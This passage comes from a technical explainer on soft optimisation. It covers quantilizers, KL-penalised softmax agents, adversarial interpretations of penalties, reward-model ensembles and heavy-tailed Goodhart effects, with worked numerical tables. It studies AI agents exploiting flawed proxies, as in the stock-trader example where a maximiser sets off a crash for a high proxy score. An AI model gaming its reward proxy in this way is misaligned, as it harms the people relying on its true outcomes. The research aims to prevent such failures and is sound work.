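This is largest when q = √(2k), where both subtracted terms equal √(2k)/2. The guaranteed value is then 1 − √(2k), which is also the cut-off score.

Suppose k is 0.02, so that the proxy is wrong by at most 2% of its range on average. The best q is 0.2.

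| q | Average proxy utility | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

The guarantee changes little near its peak, and any q between about 0.1 and 0.4 gives at least 0.75. The guarantee falls quickly as q drops below this range. At q = 0.04 the agent is guaranteed no more than an imitator, and just above q = 0.02 the guarantee reaches zero, so doing nothing would be as good.

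The best q is proportional to the square root of the budget, so the designers need a proxy that is four times as accurate on average to justify halving q, which makes the agent select twice as strongly. If k is 0.5 or more, even the best quantilizer has no positive guarantee, and the agent should do nothing.

### When the budget is wrong

In practice the designers have to estimate the budget k. Suppose its true value is still 0.02, but they assume a different value and choose the best q for that value.

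| Assumed k | q chosen | Guarantee they expect | Guarantee they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −1.005 |
| 0.0008 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four in either direction lowers the real guarantee only from 0.80 to 0.75. But designers who guess too high get more than they expected, while those who guess too low believe the guarantee is 0.90 when it is really 0.75. When the error is large, an estimate that is too high at worst makes the agent imitate or decline to act. If the estimate is too low, the loss can keep growing.

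Demski and Garrabrant describe another rule for choosing q. The designers decide the most expected hidden cost they can accept, r, and set q = k/r. This rule is simpler because it ignores the proxy scores, but that also means the designers can accept risk and gain nothing. With evenly spread scores and k = 0.02, setting r = 0.1 happens to give the best q. Setting r = 0.5 gives q = 0.04, which guarantees no more than imitation does.

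Setting q = k/r also makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in the estimate of k, because q is proportional to k instead of its square root. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the estimate of k is four times too low, the designers would choose q = 0.05 and get a real guarantee of about 0.58, compared with 0.75 in the table for the same error.

Demski and Garrabrant themselves ask how anyone would estimate k or choose r. They worry that raising r will seem to improve performance while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example with evenly spread scores, someone who can see only the proxy would watch the average rise from 0.90 to 0.995 as q fell from 0.2 to 0.01, with no sign that the guarantee had dropped from 0.80 to about −1.0.

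The stock trader has only three actions, so the best strategy stays the same over a wide range of budgets and then changes abruptly.

| Assumed k | Best strategy | Guarantee if k is right |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.01 | Set off the crash every time | 10 to 1,000 |
| About 0.01 to 1.5 | Quantilize with q = 0.3 | 5 to 10 |
| About 1.5 to 6.5 | Imitate | 0 to 5 |
| Above about 6.5 | Do nothing | 0 |

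The true figure is 1, so designers could underestimate it by a factor of 50 and still choose correctly. If they underestimated it by a factor of 200, the agent would cause the crash every time, with a true utility of −99,000.

An error that large is easy to make. Suppose the designers check the hidden cost of 10,000 decisions drawn from γ. They have about a nine in ten chance of seeing no crash, in which case the sample average will put k at zero. But that result can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a crash rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If the designers also know that a crash could do 100,000 of hidden harm, k might be as high as 30, and the agent should then do nothing. The same evidence supports recommendations at both ends of the table, so the designers need some other reason to believe that k is small.

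## How the adversary's limits determine the kind of soft optimiser

The quantilizer is the best reply to an adversary who must keep the size of the proxy's error, averaged over γ, to at most k. If the designers know something else about the error, the adversary picks from a different set of true utilities, and the best reply changes. One change to the limit makes the best reply a maximiser, and another makes it a penalised agent of the kind common in reinforcement learning and language model training.

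### Infrafunctions

The infrafunction is a general tool for studying such limits, introduced by a researcher who writes under the pen name Diffractor. An ordinary utility function gives each action a number and scores a random choice by the average of those numbers. An infrafunction starts from a whole set of utility functions and scores a random choice by its average under the worst of them:

score(π) = the lowest E_π[V] for any V in the set.

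In Taylor's game the set contains every V within the budget, and the score is the guaranteed value. In economics, *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni 2002) had already worked out the conditions under which a person's preferences between lotteries take this form. The person has "an unclear evaluation of the different outcomes", so they consider several utility functions and judge each lottery by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it.

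A score of this kind is always concave, meaning that a mixture of two random choices scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores. This is because the adversary has to pick a single V for the mixture, but could pick a different V against each choice separately. Conversely, *Infrafunctions Proofs* shows that every concave score that meets a mild continuity condition is the worst case over some set of utility functions. The set consists of every utility function whose average under each random choice is at least that choice's score.

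So an agent can have an adversary even if its designers never thought of one. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two utility functions is right. Each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to the other. The agent scores a choice by the geometric mean of its two expected utilities, a rule borrowed from bargaining theory. Either action alone scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while a fair coin toss between them scores √(½ × ½) = ½. This score is concave, so it is an infrafunction, although Diffractor doesn't know which set of utility functions the adversary would be choosing from.

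### Limiting the average error or the largest error

Diffractor's main result, the Lp ball theorem, covers a whole family of limits. Choose a number p of at least 1, and let the adversary pick any V for which

(E_γ[ |U − V|^p ])^(1/p) ≤ k.

At p = 1 this is Taylor's limit on the average error. At p = 2 it limits the root-mean-square error. Large errors count for more as p grows, and at p = ∞ only the largest error within γ's support matters.

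The guaranteed value is now

E_π[U] − k × (E_γ[ (π/γ)^s ])^(1/s), where 1/p + 1/s = 1.

The factor after k is a kind of average of the density ratio π/γ. For p = 1 it is the largest density ratio, as before. For p = 2 it is the root-mean-square density ratio, which equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from γ. For p = ∞ it is the plain average of the density ratio under γ, which is 1 for every policy that stays within the support. The more tightly the limit restricts large errors, the less the agent loses by heavily favouring a few actions. *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the formula by applying Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, to the density ratio times the hidden cost, since E_π[c] = E_γ[(π/γ) × c].

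The best policy has the form

π(a) ∝ γ(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1)

for some threshold b. (The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".) *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives this only to a "physics level of rigor", by asking when it stops helping to move a little probability from one action to another. But there is a short full proof, which reuses the adversary who cuts every score above b down to b. Choose b so that the cut uses up the whole budget:

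(E_γ[ max(U − b, 0)^p ])^(1/p) = k.

As before, no policy can then guarantee more than b, and the policy above guarantees exactly b. If Z is E_γ[max(U − b, 0)^(p−1)], the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1, then the policy's expected proxy utility is b + k^p/Z. By the formula for the guaranteed value, the adversary can take away k × k^(p−1)/Z = k^p/Z, which leaves b.

For p = 1 the exponent is zero, so every action above the threshold b keeps its relative probability under γ, and the agent is a quantilizer. For p = 2 the agent boosts each action in proportion to how far its score exceeds b, so an action 3 points above b gets three times the boost of an action 1 point above. In the limit as p approaches infinity, the agent takes the highest-scoring action in γ's support.

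With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.02, the three cases look like this:

| Limit on the error | Best policy | Average proxy utility | Largest density ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0.02 | Draw from the top 20% | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Root-mean-square at most 0.02 | Draw from the top 10.6%, favouring higher scores | 0.96 | 19 | 0.89 |
| Largest at most 0.02 | Take the highest score | 1.00 | No limit | 0.98 |

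Picking the wrong limit affects the policies differently. If only the average error is at most 0.02, the middle policy's guarantee falls from 0.89 to 0.59, and the maximiser has no guarantee. The quantilizer's guarantee improves if the true limit is stricter than the designers assumed. It rises to 0.86 if the root-mean-square error is also at most 0.02, and to 0.88 if the largest error is too.

The stronger limits give better guarantees in the table only because k is the same in every row. In practice the value of k depends on which kind of error the designers measure. Take the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000, and compare two ways in which the same total hidden cost might be spread:

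| Hidden cost | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on one action | k = 1, guarantee 956 | k = 31.6, guarantee 856 | k = 1,000, guarantee 0 |
| 1 on every action | k = 1, guarantee 956 | k = 1, guarantee 986 | k = 1, guarantee 999 |

A quantilizer therefore suits a proxy that is nearly always right but, in rare cases, disastrously wrong. If the proxy is slightly wrong everywhere and never badly wrong, quantilizing loses about 43 points, and the agent may as well maximise within the support.

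### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning methods that penalise an agent for straying from γ usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, the average under π of the logarithm of the density ratio. Such an agent maximises

E_π[U] − (1/β) × KL(π‖γ),

where β sets how hard it pursues the proxy. Its best policy is

π(a) ∝ γ(a) × exp(βU(a)),

which is often called softmax. At β = 0 the agent imitates γ, and as β grows it approaches a maximiser within γ's support.

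The penalised score is concave, so an adversary must lie behind it. Diffractor left open what kind of uncertainty about the utility function would lead an agent to softmax, while admitting to not having tried very hard to find out. The answer had been in print since 2014. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that the penalised agent is in effect playing against an imaginary adversary who can subtract a cost from each action, but pays a price that rises exponentially with the cost. Brekelmans and colleagues restated the price as a limit. The adversary may choose any hidden cost c for which

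E_γ[exp(βc)] ≤ 1.

The derivation takes a few lines. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. So for any policy π within the support, and any c that obeys the limit,

0 ≥ log E_γ[exp(βc)] ≥ E_π[βc − log(π/γ)] = β × E_π[c] − KL(π‖γ).

Rearranging gives E_π[c] ≤ KL(π‖γ)/β, so the adversary can take at most the penalty. It can take exactly that much by setting c = (1/β) log(π/γ). This choice obeys the limit because exp(βc) then equals π/γ, which averages 1 under γ. The penalised score is therefore the agent's expected true utility in the worst case.

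To find the best policy, let Z = E_γ[exp(βU)] and let π* = γ × exp(βU)/Z, which is softmax. Substituting these into the penalised score turns it into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and it guarantees (1/β) log Z.

Against softmax, the adversary's costs are c = U − (1/β) log Z, which gives every action the same true utility. To level the scores, the adversary has to raise the low ones as well as lower the high ones, which the adversary in Taylor's game never needs to do. It has to here because the limit forces the average of c under γ to be zero or less, so it must offset any hidden harm with hidden benefits elsewhere.

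Designers who think the proxy overestimates true value on average can loosen the limit from 1 to exp(βε). The adversary can then lower every policy's true value by a further ε, so the guarantee falls by ε and softmax remains the best choice.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies how a limit of this kind changes with β when ε is fixed. Its agents get a bonus for spreading their time evenly over the situations in their environment, so an even spread serves as γ. As β grows, the set of costs the adversary can choose from shrinks until it contains only costs of at most ε in every situation. As β falls towards zero, the set grows to include every cost that averages at most ε. In the second case, hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms without restriction, and only imitation has any guarantee.

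Ashlag and colleagues also tested the bonus by training simulated agents on a manipulation task and then putting an obstacle on the best route. Agents with the more usual bonus, for varying their actions, tended to keep to one route with some random variation around it, and could fail badly when it was blocked. Agents with the bonus for covering many situations often went round the obstacle.

### Softmax and rare disasters

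The quantilizer and softmax follow from very different limits on the hidden cost of rare actions. In Taylor's game, which leads to the quantilizer, an action with probability γ(a) can have a hidden cost as high as k/γ(a), so an action that is ten times rarer can be ten times worse. Under the limit for softmax, the cost can be at most (1/β) log(1/γ(a)), so making an action ten times rarer adds only about 2.3/β to its maximum cost.

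In the stock trader example, the crash's hidden harm of 100,000 is within the limit only if β is below about 0.000115, and at such low values the agent barely differs from an imitator. No value of β makes softmax better than imitation here. Raising β makes research slightly more likely, but it makes the crash more likely much faster, because the crash's proxy score is 100 times as high. Expected true utility falls from the imitator's 5.5 as soon as β rises above zero, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.3 reaches about 6.7.

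The trader is a hard case for softmax because the worst action also has by far the highest score. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two agents are closer. At β = 10, softmax has an average proxy utility of 0.90, the same as the 0.2-quantilizer.

| | Softmax, β = 10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy utility | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 5 |
| KL divergence from γ | 1.30 | 1.61 |
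| Guarantee if the average error is at most 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Guarantee under the limit for softmax | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Each agent does better against the adversary it was built for. A low KL divergence doesn't ensure a low density ratio for every action, so designers worried about a single rare disaster shouldn't rely on the KL divergence alone.

### Every penalty has an adversary

The argument for softmax works for other penalties too. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general version for reinforcement learning. If Ω(π) is any convex penalty (one for which mixing two policies never costs more than the average of their penalties), it can be written, under mild conditions, as

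Ω(π) = the highest value of E_π[c] − Ω*(c) over all possible costs c.

Here Ω*(c), the convex conjugate of Ω, is the amount subtracted from the adversary's harm when it chooses the cost c. The penalty on the agent is the most harm that an adversary could do after this subtraction. Husain and colleagues also show that the best penalised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the adversary's worst-case reward. For softmax this result is rather trivial, since the worst-case reward makes every action equally good.

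Ortega and Lee apply the same method to finance. An investor who trades off a portfolio's expected return against its variance faces an adversary that incurs a quadratic penalty for changing the returns. If the agent's own objective has no penalty term, the adversary is powerless and the agent trusts its proxy completely.

The economists Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) also arrived at softmax, in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, while explaining why people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. In one of their models, a person is unsure of her own tastes and guards against a hostile Nature, which picks her true utility at a cost. If Nature's cost is exponential, the person's choices follow softmax. They cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which most subjects varied their answers to a question asked several times in a row, even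 though they knew it would be repeated. Subjects typically explained that they didn't know which option was best and didn't want to commit to one.

The equivalence also saves computing time. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to optimise a penalised objective instead of searching for the worst reward directly. But the standard results mostly assume that the adversary alters the reward in each situation separately, which excludes the correlation limit that Liu and colleagues use.

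Every convex penalty has an adversary, so finding one is no evidence that the penalty is a good idea. Ortega and Lee make the similar point that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that makes it optimal. To justify a penalty, designers need a reason to believe that the real hidden cost obeys the limit the penalty implies for the adversary.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gets the same KL-penalised objective from a smaller set, in which the adversary can't trade one action off against another because each action has its own ceiling, (1/β) log(π(a)/γ(a)), which depends on the agent's policy. The worst case is the same in both sets, so the agent behaves identically. But the larger set gives a stronger guarantee, because it covers more ways the proxy might be wrong.

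Writing the penalty slightly differently can also change the apparent guarantee without changing the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning agents often get a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied their actions are. This bonus differs from a KL penalty with an even γ only by a constant, so the best policy is the same. But Brekelmans and colleagues found that earlier work using the entropy form had reached two odd conclusions: the agent had no guarantee even when the proxy was exactly right, and a stronger bonus made it less robust. The first arose because the entropy form limits the adversary by requiring exp(βc) to sum to at most 1 over all the actions, whereas the KL form applies that limit to the average. With two or more actions, a cost of zero everywhere breaks the entropy form's limit. Both conclusions disappear when γ is put back into the limit.

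### Adversaries that use the agent's own uncertainty

So far the designers have had a single proxy and a single number for its error. Often they also know that the proxy is more reliable for some actions than for others.

One source of such knowledge is disagreement. Developers who train language models on human ratings usually train a reward model first, which is a second network that predicts the ratings and serves as the proxy. They can train several reward models and compare their scores for the same response. Earlier researchers had combined the scores in three ways, by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one adversary, who changes how much weight each reward model gets and pays a KL cost for doing so. In the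 notation used here, the resulting score for a response is

−(1/β) log(average of exp(−βUᵢ)),

where Uᵢ is the score from reward model i.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and two give it 0. When β is near zero, the adversary can hardly change the weights, so the combined score is close to the average, 0.8. The combined score falls to 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 10, and approaches the lowest score, 0, as β grows. The variance rule instead subtracts β/2 times the variance from the average, which is exact only if the scores are normally distributed. At β = 20 it gives −0.8, which is below all ten scores, while the exact combined score is 0.08.

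This adversary can only choose among the scores that the reward models give. If all ten models make the same mistake, the adversary can't exploit it, so the agent gets no protection from it. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work that found such shared mistakes in practice.

In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed a soft optimiser that combines this kind of knowledge with Taylor's reliance on γ. The agent learns a distribution φ over the possible true utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps from examples of people doing a task well and badly. For each action a, φ(v|a) is the probability density that φ gives to a true utility of v. The designers assume that the truth is not too surprising by the standards of φ, on average over γ:

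E_γ[ −log φ(V(a)|a) ] ≤ B.

This is a generalisation bound, which limits a learned model's average error on new cases from the same source as its training data. Designers can estimate one by testing φ on examples they kept out of training and adding a statistical margin.

Gillen then reuses the quantilizer's argument. If the surprise is shifted so that it is never negative, its average under π is at most the largest density ratio of π to γ times its average under γ. The adversary may pick any V that meets this looser bound, and the agent looks for the π with the best worst case. As in Taylor's game, the adversary has more freedom when the agent departs further from γ.

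Gillen solved some toy cases numerically. In some, the best policy looks like a quantilizer. In others, it leaves out the highest-ranked actions because the uncertainty in φ is too high for them.

Uncertainty can rule out an action with a high score. In the extreme case, φ spreads its density evenly from 0 to 1 for some action. A true utility of 0 is then no more surprising than any other value, so the adversary can assign it without using up any of the surprise it is allowed, and the agent gains nothing by taking the action.

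A simplified version shows the milder cases. Ignore the scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that φ is a bell curve around U(a) with standard deviation σ(a). If the adversary has to obey only the original bound under γ, the bound limits the average of (c/σ)², and the best policy is

π(a) ∝ γ(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)/σ(a)².

This is the p = 2 policy with less weight on actions whose scores are uncertain. Suppose b is 0.5 and two actions are equally common under γ. One scores 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other scores 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent takes the second nearly seven times as often as the first, despite its lower score.

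Gillen's method is a principled version of the earlier suggestion to draw from the 85th to the 95th percentile. That band makes sense only if the designers have a reason to distrust the top 5%, and they have one if φ becomes less certain towards the top.

The discount then helps only if φ is uncertain where it may be wrong. Gillen argues that learning where to be uncertain is easier than learning human values, because a rule as simple as "be less certain the further a situation is from the training examples" may be enough. But if φ is confidently wrong about a rare action at the top of its ranking, the discount does nothing, and only its limited density ratio protects the agent, as with an ordinary quantilizer.

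The bound may also be much higher than the true value. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its actual error was about 1.8%. In Taylor's game with evenly spread scores, overestimating k by the same factor of about nine would make q about three times too large. The guarantee would still hold, but the agent would select only a third as strongly as the true k would justify. Gillen expects people will be tempted to bypass limits like this to get more capable systems.

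## When the adversarial assumption is justified

Every limit on the adversary is a claim about how the proxy can be wrong, and the claim may be false. In the February 2019 essay, Carey sorts these claims by how large the hidden gains and losses can be. Some favour quantilizing, and others favour maximising or plain imitation. Other researchers doubt that the agent needs to assume an adversary at all. They would have the designers describe their uncertainty about V with probabilities and let the agent maximise the expected value of V.

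### Hidden losses, hidden gains, or both

Carey calls the agent's task a robust reward problem. The agent knows U, γ and k, and looks for the best guarantee against every hidden cost c that belongs to some permitted family and satisfies

E_γ[c] ≤ k.

This average keeps the sign of the error, so a hidden benefit counts as a negative cost. The best policy depends on what the family contains.

| Possible hidden effects | Best policy | Guarantee |
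|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilize, or imitate if U is too flat | m(q) − k/q |
| Losses of at most L, gains of any size | Maximise or imitate, whichever guarantees more | max U − L, or E_γ[U] − k |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitate | E_γ[U] − k |

If there are only losses, c is never negative, and the theorem about capped density ratios applies.

If losses have a cap L, the agent can't lose more than L whatever it does, so it may as well take the highest score. Its only serious alternative is to imitate, because no policy in between beats both. Suppose a policy's smallest density ratio is r. The adversary gives every action a hidden cost of L except the one with that smallest ratio, where it puts a hidden benefit just large enough to bring the average down to k. The agent collects only r times as much of this benefit as an imitator would, so its guarantee is

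E_π[U] − L + r × (L − k).

A quantilizer with q below 1 gives some actions zero probability, so its r is zero and its guarantee is m(q) − L, no better than the maximiser's. In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions and k = 1, the agent should maximise if L is below about 500 and imitate if L is higher.

Quantilizing becomes useful again if the designers can also rule out hidden gains, so that each action's hidden cost c lies between 0 and L. To hold every action down to a level b, the adversary must subtract max U − b from the top scorer's value, which it can't do if L is smaller than that. The best guarantee is then the larger of b, which the best quantilizer achieves, and max U − L, which the maximiser achieves. In the thousand-action example b is about 956, so the agent should maximise only if no action can have a hidden cost above about 44. For the stock trader the threshold is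 about 993, and the crash has a hidden cost of 100,000, so the trader should quantilize.

If gains and losses can both be of any size, any departure from γ, however slight, is dangerous, because the adversary can use hidden benefits to cancel hidden harms in the average under γ. The earlier example did this with a harm of 10,000 and a benefit of 9,000.

### Why Taylor's quantilizer survives hidden gains

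Taylor's game also allows gains and losses of any size, but the quantilizer has a guarantee there because Taylor limits E_γ[|c|], the average size of the error. Carey instead limits E_γ[c], where gains offset losses, so each gain allows a further loss.

Designers should therefore ask whether they know the average signed error or the average size of the error. A trading firm that compares its total profit with the total effect of its trades learns only the signed average, because good and bad surprises cancel in the totals. To learn the average size, it has to check trades one at a time.

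Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the proxy's net overstatement of true utility is at most 0.02, and its absolute error is at most 0.2. Designers who know only the first bound should imitate, which guarantees 0.48. Those who know only the second should quantilize with q ≈ 0.63, which guarantees just 0.37. For designers who know both, overstatements and understatements add up to at most 0.2 on average, and overstatements exceed understatements by at most 0.02, so overstatements alone average at most 0.11. The best q is then about 0.47, which guarantees 0.53.

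### When quantilizing pays

Carey doubts that any cap on gains or losses is realistic in general, since the actions of people and AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms. For a fully general, autonomous task, Carey would assume that both can be unlimited, because even the demonstrated actions may have complex effects far into the future. Under that assumption, imitation is the only policy with a guarantee. Carey takes some comfort from this, because researchers could work on systems that imitate human reasoning, for example by splitting a hard question into small ones that people could answer. However, the advantage of such systems over people would mostly be speed rather than better reasoning.

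For narrower tasks, Carey lists four conditions under which quantilizing should beat imitation:

1. It is enough for the agent to do better than the human demonstrator by a small factor, 1/q.
2. The designers have put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations.
3. The agent doesn't make enormous, unnoticed benefits any rarer than they were.
4. U varies enough between actions to make a departure from γ worthwhile.

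The stock trader meets the four conditions fairly well. People already do research 30% of the time, the demonstrations show that crashes are very rare, and research earns twice as much as the index fund. The third condition is the hardest to check, because there is no record of benefits that went unnoticed. In 2019, Carey thought it was still an open question whether any realistic and important task meets all four.

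### Replacing the adversary with beliefs

If the agent instead has a correct probability distribution over V, no strategy, randomised or not, does better on average than taking the action with the highest expected V given everything the agent has observed, including the proxy scores.

Such an agent also avoids the systematic disappointment of regressional Goodhart, because expected V already allows for the luck in the top scores.

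Suppose V and the hidden cost c are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, like skill and luck in the basketball trial. Then half of any score is luck on average:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the action with the highest score is still the right choice. With 1,000 such actions, the maximiser's expected true utility is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the 0.1-quantilizer's is only about 1.2, so soft optimisation loses nearly half of the available gain when the errors are like these.

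### Errors with heavy tails

The bell curve matters here because it makes very large errors extremely rare, whereas very large values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. If two bell-curve quantities add up to a high total, each has usually contributed a moderate amount. With two heavy-tailed quantities, a very high total usually comes almost entirely from one of them, which is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

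*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives conditions for this when V and c are independent. If c is subexponential, a somewhat stricter property than having a heavy tail, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true utility of the actions that qualify falls back to its level without selection as the agent demands ever higher scores. If the tail of c is lighter than an exponential curve, harder selection keeps raising V as far as V can go. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds a similar split when the agent is subject to a KL penalty.

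A proxy can look very good before this happens. Suppose, for example, that V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the error is independent of V and never less than 0.01, with probability (0.01/x)^2.5 of exceeding any larger amount x. The error then averages less than 0.02, and the correlation between U and V is above 0.998.

| Quantilizer's fraction q | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 |
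| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.84 |
| 0.00001 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 0.58 |

Here a quantilizer beats a maximiser on average, even without an adversary. An agent that knows the shape of the error does better still, because it can calculate that expected V peaks at a score of about 1.01 and take an action with that score. This is another case where a reader's earlier suggestion to draw from just below the top would be right.

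El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse several combinations of tails for the goal and the error. They call the effect weak Goodhart when further selection is useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm. If both goal and error follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential curve, the goal levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal rises and then falls, as in the table. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, stronger selection works better.

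El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on selection for cases where the error may have a heavy tail. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of the options, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough guide. In the table, it would stop the agent at about 5%, although true utility is still rising at 1%. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the harm starts only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

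All these results assume that error is independent of true utility, V. Under that assumption, a high score can't make a low V more likely than it was before, so at worst selection achieves nothing. Without independence, selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has a heavier tail where V is lower. Harder selection then makes the expected V fall without limit.

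Their simulation of a recommendation system shows a milder version. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has already recommended, and the measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the algorithm with the highest score on the measure (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539.

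An agent that relies on beliefs about V therefore needs to know how its largest errors are distributed and whether they tend to coincide with bad outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list this as an open problem, because learning the shape of a distribution's tail takes many samples, and the samples are often biased. Designers who try to estimate k face much the same difficulty, as with the stock trader's rare crash.

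### When the beliefs become another proxy

Abram Demski once held that reasoning with probabilities solves regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). If it is unsafe to maximise one utility function that is nearly right, he questions whether it is safe to maximise a weighted average of many, since the average is also nearly right. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure before it fails, but it may fail just as badly.

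The argument for maximising expected V assumes that the agent's distribution is correct. A real agent has to use an estimate, because a complete description of what people might want is too complicated to write down or compute with. As *Embedded Agency* warned, a powerful search will find the actions that such an estimate overrates. In the heavy-tailed example, an agent that assumed the errors followed a bell curve would take the top scorer every time. Any beliefs the agent held about the errors in its estimate would also be estimates.

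Demski suggests that agents need to be calibrated, meaning that no simple correction would systematically improve their estimates. An agent that has often seen its high estimates turn out too high should lower them. This helps with regressional Goodhart, where the agent can learn from many similar cases. It helps much less with extremal Goodhart, because the agent has rarely or never seen such extreme values.

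Broad uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent gives the designers' true utility function a weight of 40%, and an option that is terrible by that function scores well on all the other candidates. The average may well favour that option. If all the candidates use the same scale, the true function needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any influence. Demski grants that this is a worst case. Candidates with a lot of weight usually match human judgement in many respects, so it is hard for an option to score well on most of them and terribly on the true one. But the true function may not be on the agent's list, and people may not have an exact utility function.

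Demski likes quantilizers because they let an agent optimise harder only as it becomes more certain about the utility function. Maximising expected V does not limit optimisation in this way, however uncertain the agent is.

### Putting what people know into the utility function

Armstrong, who wrote the earlier argument about satisficers, thinks that many failures blamed on maximising come from designers leaving out things they already know. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (Armstrong, 2018) gives an example with 1,005 variables. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to divide among the variables, and putting x units into a variable raises it from 0 to √x.

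An agent that counts only the 5 known variables spends 200 units on each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves the rest at zero. If V is the average of all 105 variables that matter, this agent's expected V is 0.67. An agent that maximises expected V spends about 67 units on each known variable and 0.67 on each of the other 1,000. This raises expected V to 1.17, although the agent doesn't know which of the 1,000 matter.

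The agent becomes more cautious if V is the lowest of the 105 variables instead of their average. Using the lowest reflects the view that human value is fragile, so that a world missing one important thing may be nearly worthless. Any variable might be the one that matters, so the agent raises all of them equally. Armstrong then makes some variables much harder to raise. If 40 are harder to raise, the chance that people care about none of them is only about 1.4%, so the agent raises those too, behaving conservatively even though it is only maximising an expected value.

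Diminishing returns have a similar effect. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that is 50.1% sure people want it in the left square and 49.9% sure they want it in the right one. If each turn in the correct square is worth the same, the robot should go left and stay there forever. Someone who wants it on the right would have agreed to this rule before knowing which probability was larger, even though the result looks like a failure. If each further turn in the same square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot keeps moving between the two. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes like staying left forever because they know their own values have diminishing returns, even when the utility functions they write down don't.

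Armstrong concludes that designers needn't unduly fear maximising if four conditions hold:

- The agent averages over the possible utility functions, instead of picking the likeliest one.
- The right utility function is among them, and the agent doesn't give it less weight for being complicated.
- All the functions are on comparable scales, so that none dominates merely because it takes large values.
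- The agent takes account of any diminishing returns.

Armstrong expects the second to be the hardest to ensure. The 1,005-variable example assumes it, because the agent is given the full list. Readers asked whether the method could handle other agents who exploit the measure, or values that change, and Armstrong said it couldn't.

### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

The list matters because a maximiser can sacrifice anything that isn't on it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which the agent has limited resources and the proxy depends on only some of the features that people value. If any other feature is above its lowest possible level, the agent can raise its score by cutting that feature and spending the saved resources on something the proxy counts. It therefore drives every feature outside the proxy to its lowest level.

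In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. A maximiser that starts with 3 units of each ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 units of each, it ends with the same amounts, so the total rises from 4.

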